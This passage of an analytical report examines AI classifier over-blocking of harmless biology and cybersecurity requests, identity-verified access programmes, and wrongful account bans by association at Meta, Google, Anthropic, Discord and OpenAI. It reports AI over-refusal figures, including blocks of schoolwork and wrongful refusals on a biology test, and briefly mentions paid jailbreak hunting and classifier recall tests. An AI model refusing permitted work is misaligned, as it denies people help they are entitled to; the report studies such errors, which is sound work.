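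Taken at face value, the figure means that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer at least 85% of the biology requests blocked under the old rules two months later. However, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the same improvement as an 85% fall in blocking of harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. This narrower claim leaves out the research questions that Fable 5 still blocks, so less than 85% of all the original blocking may have proved unnecessary.

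Anthropic may not have been able to allow those requests in June, because letting more schoolwork through the classifier it had then might also have let through more of the dangerous research. The revision shows that careful rules and better training data could separate out much of the harmless material, so much of the blocking happened because Anthropic launched before that work was done.

Whether the new classifier is better depends on how many harmful requests it misses. Suppose the old one blocked 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and the new one blocks 150. If those 150 include all ten harmful requests, precision rises from 1% to 6.7% with no loss of safety. If they include only five, the new classifier misses half of the harmful requests the old one caught. Fallbacks fall by 85% in both cases. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger"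 for harmful and dual-use research content, but gave no miss rate.

Anthropic disclosed more about cybersecurity. In a test in which the model tried to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (a recall of 99.3%), after an average of 27 turns. The test covered one type of long task, and nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. They found none in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

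*BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models handle biological requests, reports both kinds of error for other Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly answered 14 prompts and wrongly refused 33, while Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly answered 20 and wrongly refused 28. Opus 4.8, which handled Fable 5's blocked requests at launch, wrongly answered 22. Sending a request to a weaker model therefore limits how capable the help is but does not guarantee a refusal.

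The cybersecurity margin also shrank. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities but not write code to exploit them. Finding vulnerabilities was the main thing the June bypass had unlocked. Anthropic had widened the margin under pressure by training a classifier to block that work, then allowed it about two months later.

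Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) says refusals were still frequent on tasks related to biology and cybersecurity. On one coding test, 23 of 267 tasks needed a fallback, and counting them as failures lowered the score from 85% to 79%. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) still described the safeguards on its public models as blocking "most cyber work".

### Credentials in place of topics

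A classifier that receives only a request cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone posing as one, so AI companies have begun to check who is making each request. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos and other models with looser biology safeguards, and its Cyber Verification Program offers security professionals three levels of access.

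OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that individuals can verify their identity and companies can request access for whole teams. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check. Since September 2026, they have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device or return to standard access.

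Identity checks replace one association, the topic of a question, with another, the user's job. Neither a job at a university or security company nor a question about viruses is evidence of what someone will do with a particular answer. A job may still be a better proxy, because faking a career takes more effort than rewording a question. Unlike topic filters, identity checks also make it possible to revoke a named user's access or prosecute them for misuse, which may deter some people whatever their intentions.

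Suppose 10,000 people want Fable's help with virology, and five of them plan to cause harm. An institution would vouch for 4,000 of the 10,000, including one of the five. Blocking the topic for everyone stops all five but turns away 9,995 harmless people. Admitting only people an institution would vouch for helps 3,999 harmless people, but it lets in one attacker and still excludes 5,996 harmless people. Whether that is better than blocking everyone depends mostly on how dangerous the one attacker is.

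That attacker may be the most dangerous of the five. Anthropic justified its biology block partly by citing a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. Scientists in such a programme could have genuine degrees and posts at real institutions, which a lone amateur would lack. Credential checks are therefore likely to work best against the least capable attackers. A company can reduce this problem by also asking about the work. OpenAI asks for a professional use case as well as identification in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for security professionals. It does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

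Staff at recognised organisations, especially in the United States, gain most. At its September launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to add partners in the US and abroad. The biology programme had enrolled only its first participants. An independent researcher, a student without a supervisor to vouch for them or a scientist at a little-known foreign laboratory may ask the same question as an approved professional, for the same reason, but find it much harder to get access.

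Affiliation can also pass from one person to another. Anthropic's discounted plan for scientists accepts only heads of laboratories at academic or nonprofit institutions, or people of equivalent rank, who can then add their laboratory's other researchers. The plan does not loosen any safeguards, and Anthropic said in August that biology and chemistry researchers on it would still be limited to its Opus models. If a verification programme used the same rule to grant looser safeguards, it would spread trust from an initial trusted person to others, as the Spanish social network Tuenti did when it ranked accounts by their friendships. One careless laboratory head could then admit an attacker, and a capable researcher without a laboratory would have nobody to add them.

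## Account bans at Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI

When Claude Fable 5 blocks a request, the user loses one answer, but a banned user can lose years of messages and photos, or a business. The company may also ban other accounts that belong to the same person or seem to.

### Links that count against an account

Companies publish little about how they connect accounts. Meta's *Account Integrity* policy lets the company disable an account that has the same owner as a disabled one, was created to get around an earlier ban, or shows "close linkage" with a network of accounts that break the rules. The policy does not specify what evidence establishes ownership or linkage. Likely evidence includes shared devices, network addresses, payment cards and recovery contacts, but two people can share any of these. For example, a daughter who sets up her father's account may enter her own phone number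 as the recovery contact.

Meta's *Disabling accounts* page also lists some weaker associations. Meta may disable an account or limit its features because the user liked or saved posts that break the rules, or belonged to a group that Meta removed for serious violations such as child sexual exploitation. Group membership is weaker evidence than liking a post, because a group can change after people join it.

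Anthropic bans accounts created in countries where it does not offer Claude. Location is itself the violation, but a company usually has to infer it from a network address, which may not show where someone is if they use a VPN (a service that routes traffic through another place). Anthropic also puts whole organisations on hold for unusual activity. This affects members whose own accounts are in good standing, though they can ask for a review.

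### Tracing networks of fraudulent accounts

Banning a single account does little to stop someone who has many. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It accused them of copying Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. In DeepSeek's case, the clues included shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a keen programmer could easily reach, so many might have looked ordinary on their own. OpenAI also bans networks, and reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 since February 2024.

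Links between accounts can also help a company stop someone it has already caught. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who twice posted a picture of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta permanently disabled the account and others linked to the same user, two of which had also targeted the journalist. The Board agreed that the main account deserved a permanent ban. Meta had evidence of a hostile act before it followed any links, and the posts on the two linked accounts that targeted the journalist supported the connection.

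The Board also wants social media companies to share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence, including details of the threat such as its source and target. If one company misjudges an account, all the others could repeat the mistake, but the details would at least let each company judge the evidence for itself.

### How a wrongful ban spreads

The Board received more than 750 public comments on the case, mostly from users who did not understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Some had opened a new account to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes customer support, but this did not help. Some reported that Meta then disabled the new account too, because it does not allow banned users to create another. TechCrunch's *Meta users say paying for Verified support has been useless* quotes an Instagram user who reported a ban for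 "creating accounts while suspended", but denied ever being suspended or making another account. If that is true, Meta may have linked the user to somebody else's account.

Suppose a platform wrongly bans Elif for fraud. She opens a second account to contact support, and the platform bans it for evasion. Her husband uses the same laptop and recovery number, so the platform links his account to the two banned ones and bans it as well. Its records now show a network of three banned accounts, all resulting from one mistake. A reviewer who considers the second ban separately will uphold it, because Elif did open an account while banned. To undo the damage, the platform would have to recheck every linked account when it reversed the first ban.

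Strangers can also create links. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Facebook users lost their profiles because spam Instagram accounts had become linked to them. It found no sign that anyone had broken into the Facebook accounts and could not establish how the links arose. These users were in much the same position as the celebrities who received unsolicited payments from Tornado Cash.

### The Google suspension of November 2026

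On 28 November 2026 a developer called Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. Google told him that someone appeared to have created or used the account with multiple others to break its rules, and that a bot might have created it (Faisal 2026, *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake*). Noah blamed Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, which required him to pass an identity check before he could use its models. The ban came while he was trying to complete that check (Sharma 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*). Millions of people saw his post, and Google restored the account within a day.

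In a statement on 30 November, Google instead blamed automated systems that look for signs of hijacking or abuse. It called the suspension "a mistake on our part" that "has nothing to do with AI usage". IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also blaming "automated account security signals". Noah attributed the suspension to leaving the account idle for a long time and then activating a trial. Faisal writes that Google confirmed this, but neither the inactivity nor the trial appears in the quoted parts of its statement.

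It is therefore unproven that Google banned the account for its association with others. In its notice, Google alleged a connection with other accounts, but in its reported statements it did not explain whether its systems had found one. The wording may be standard text for several kinds of alarm. Noah described the account as a secondary one, so he had at least two, as many people do.

Account hijacking and bot networks also call for different treatment of the account owner, who is the victim of a hijacking but the culprit behind a bot network. A temporary lock is reasonable in both cases because it keeps out any hijacker, but accusing the owner of breaking the rules makes sense only if they ran the bots.

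If Noah's explanation is right, there was some reason for the alarm. Fraudsters can leave accounts idle until they need them, and free trials are worth stealing. But anyone who returns to an old account to try a new product behaves in the same way. Under Meta's policy, the company may ask for more information about empty accounts that have long been dormant. Google moved in that direction on 1 December, when it began expanding text-message verification so that more users could lift a suspension themselves. Verification takes a real owner seconds, but somebody with 1,000 fake accounts needs access to many phone numbers.

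Google also rewrote Antigravity's terms. Sharma (2026), in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*, reports that users who break them can now lose access only to Antigravity, not the rest of their Google account, and can appeal. The change would not have helped Noah, because the fraud systems can still lock a whole account. Noah had a viral post and a promise of help from a Google DeepMind employee, but most people have only the appeal form.

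A second complaint that weekend came from the developer Ed Andersen, who reported that Google had frozen his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his Android phone. The freeze stopped his advertising income and suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that pays creators. The services clearly belonged to the same person, but a suspicious purchase is little reason to suspect someone's videos. The freeze may have spread simply because the other services depend on the payments account.

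### Wrongful bans with other causes

Association does not explain every wrongful ban. In 2025 more than 500 people complained to the BBC about bans on Facebook and Instagram, according to MyJoyOnline. Meta often reversed bans after the BBC raised them, which suggests that its ordinary appeals had missed mistakes, but it did not explain what caused the mistakes.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises cases from The New York Times. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers until Meta banned their accounts for alleged fraud and deception. Meta rejected their appeal a week later and did not allow another. The article does not identify what triggered the ban. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, had her accounts seized by hackers and then lost them over alleged child exploitation material.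 Meta may have correctly identified the material but wrongly held Rodney responsible for it.

Meta replied that its older tools had issued all five bans the newspaper raised. It claims that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. Without the staff's error rate, users can't tell how often the new tools are wrong. If staff were wrong in 10% of cases, the new tools would be wrong in 8.7%. The number of wrongful bans could still rise if the tools handled more cases than the staff had.

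Discord, a chat platform, uses software that compares uploaded images with known illegal material. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* that the software wrongly matched harmless pictures containing grids, such as chessboards and screenshots from the game Minecraft. 楊 (2026) explains in *Discord出大包...AI誤判近萬人被封鎖 傳Minecraft截圖也不行* that a match should only have paused the user's image uploads until a reviewer had looked at the picture. Instead, one bug caused the system to ban the account immediately, and another kept the ban in place even after a reviewer had cleared the image.

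These bugs affected about 8,200 accounts from May 2026 and about 200 more over one weekend in July, and Discord has restored them all. The image matching was imprecise, but if the process had worked as designed, the users would only have been temporarily unable to upload pictures. Discord's reviewers had been clearing some of these images, so its records presumably contained evidence of the problem well before the public complaints.

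OpenAI users have complained of bans for "cyber abuse" that they say they did not commit. A user who had hacked someone would also have reason to deny it, so the complaints cannot establish how often OpenAI is wrong, or whether an attack, the topic of a conversation or a link to another account triggered a ban.

### What Anthropic's appeal figures reveal

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals every six months. The table combines the January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) with the July edition.

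| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Reversals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold and its reversals about 25-fold. A larger share of the bans may have been wrong, or Anthropic may have reviewed appeals more carefully, or it may have banned more people for reasons that are easy to disprove. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened, because Anthropic does not break the totals down by reason. A higher reversal rate can even be good for users, since a company that rejected every appeal would have a rate of zero.

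The share of appeals that succeed depends heavily on who appeals. If fraudsters had used software to file another 398,000 appeals with no chance of success in early 2026, that share would have halved to 5.3%, even though Anthropic would have made the same mistakes.

Neither percentage is a false positive rate, because calculating that requires the total number of harmless accounts, including all those that Anthropic never banned. Reversals as a share of bans come closer to measuring something else, the share of bans that are wrong (one minus precision), but they include a mistake only if the user appealed and the reviewer agreed. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, then

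wrongful bans = reversals ÷ (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

Anthropic publishes neither of the shares in brackets. The following assumptions all fit its figures for early 2026.

| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
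| 10% | 50% | 840,000 | 7.4% |
| 5% | 50% | 1,680,000 | 14.7% |

Even 42,000 is not a firm minimum, because Anthropic may have given some users who broke the rules a second chance.

### Reviewing bans at random

A random sample of bans would be much more informative, because it would include people who never appealed. Suppose independent reviewers examined 2,000 of the 11.4 million bans and found that 100 were wrong. Then an estimated 5% of all bans would be wrong, with a margin of about one percentage point, or between roughly 460,000 and 680,000 people. If Anthropic also had 100 million harmless accounts, its false positive rate would be only about 0.6%, even though one ban in 20 was a mistake. Sampling the bans for each reason separately could show, for instance, that shared payment cards are reliable evidence and shared network addresses are not.

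The reviewers would need evidence beyond what led to the ban. They can read a user's prompts to check for requests for malware. If the only evidence is a shared card, the company could ask the account's owner to explain the link, or leave a few randomly chosen low-risk accounts open and monitor them. Leaving accounts open avoids the selective labels problem, but it would be reckless with a suspected terrorist.

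### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's decision to suspend their account. Platforms must explain each moderation decision, as heise online's *50 million times right* notes, and offer an internal complaints process that is not fully automated. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. These include decisions about individual posts as well as account bans, so the 30% rate is weak evidence about bans. In the first half of 2025, independent bodies examined more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and other platforms, according to Agence Europe. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved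 (eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). Like Anthropic's reversal rate, these figures cover only people who complained.

Account bans have proved much harder to review. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these independent bodies, had received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts by March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Over 5,000 were eligible, but the platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150 cases. The centre overturned the ban in 35% of the cases where they did. The share of wrongful bans among the other cases could be higher, if platforms were more willing to supply content when they expected to win, or lower, if many of those appeals came from fraudsters.

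When a platform does not supply the content, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default. It made 7,378 such decisions in a year, 72% of its total, most of them about suspensions. The decisions are not binding, so a user can win and remain banned. MyJoyOnline reports that Meta provided the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases about account bans. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, identifies platform participation and information-sharing as limits on how well the system works.

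The procedure is also poorly suited to bans by association. The centre asks for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules, but an account banned because of its links may never have posted any such content. Most of the eligible suspensions were for alleged violations of "account policies", which at Meta include rules on shared ownership and linked networks. To review a ban based on such links, the centre would need the evidence for them. The centre also excludes disputes about hacked accounts and child sexual abuse material, so it could not have helped Athenia Rodney even if she had lived in the EU.

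The EU's Digital Services Act only partly covers AI companies. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about six social media and video platforms, but not about Claude or ChatGPT.

### Whether explaining a ban helps attackers

Companies argue that detailed explanations teach attackers how to avoid the next ban. If a gang runs 1,000 accounts and the platform reveals that the 200 it banned shared a payment card, the gang can replace the card and change nothing else. The Act accepts a version of this argument, since it doesn't require platforms to give reasons for removing deceptive commercial content posted in bulk.

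The argument for secrecy is weaker for links that cost money to avoid. A gang that knows the platform checks payment cards still has to get more cards. Large gangs can also work out many of the rules by varying their accounts and seeing which survive, whereas an innocent person with one account cannot experiment. Secrecy is most useful for signals that attackers could easily change if they knew about them, such as the exact number of accounts that may share an address.

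Fear of helping attackers is also a poor reason to refuse a proper review, because a platform can follow the Oversight Board's advice without publishing its thresholds. The Board recommends that platforms tell users which rule they broke and whether automation played a part, and let them reply in writing. It adds that an appeal is not effective if the same automated process considers the same information again.

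When a ban is based on a linked account, the user also needs to know what the link is. Naming the other account could expose a stranger if the connection is false, but the platform could describe the link instead, for example by saying that someone used the same phone number for fraud in March. A user who received that number in April could then prove it with a phone contract. Google reportedly told Noah only that there were multiple other accounts, so he had no way to show that they were not his.
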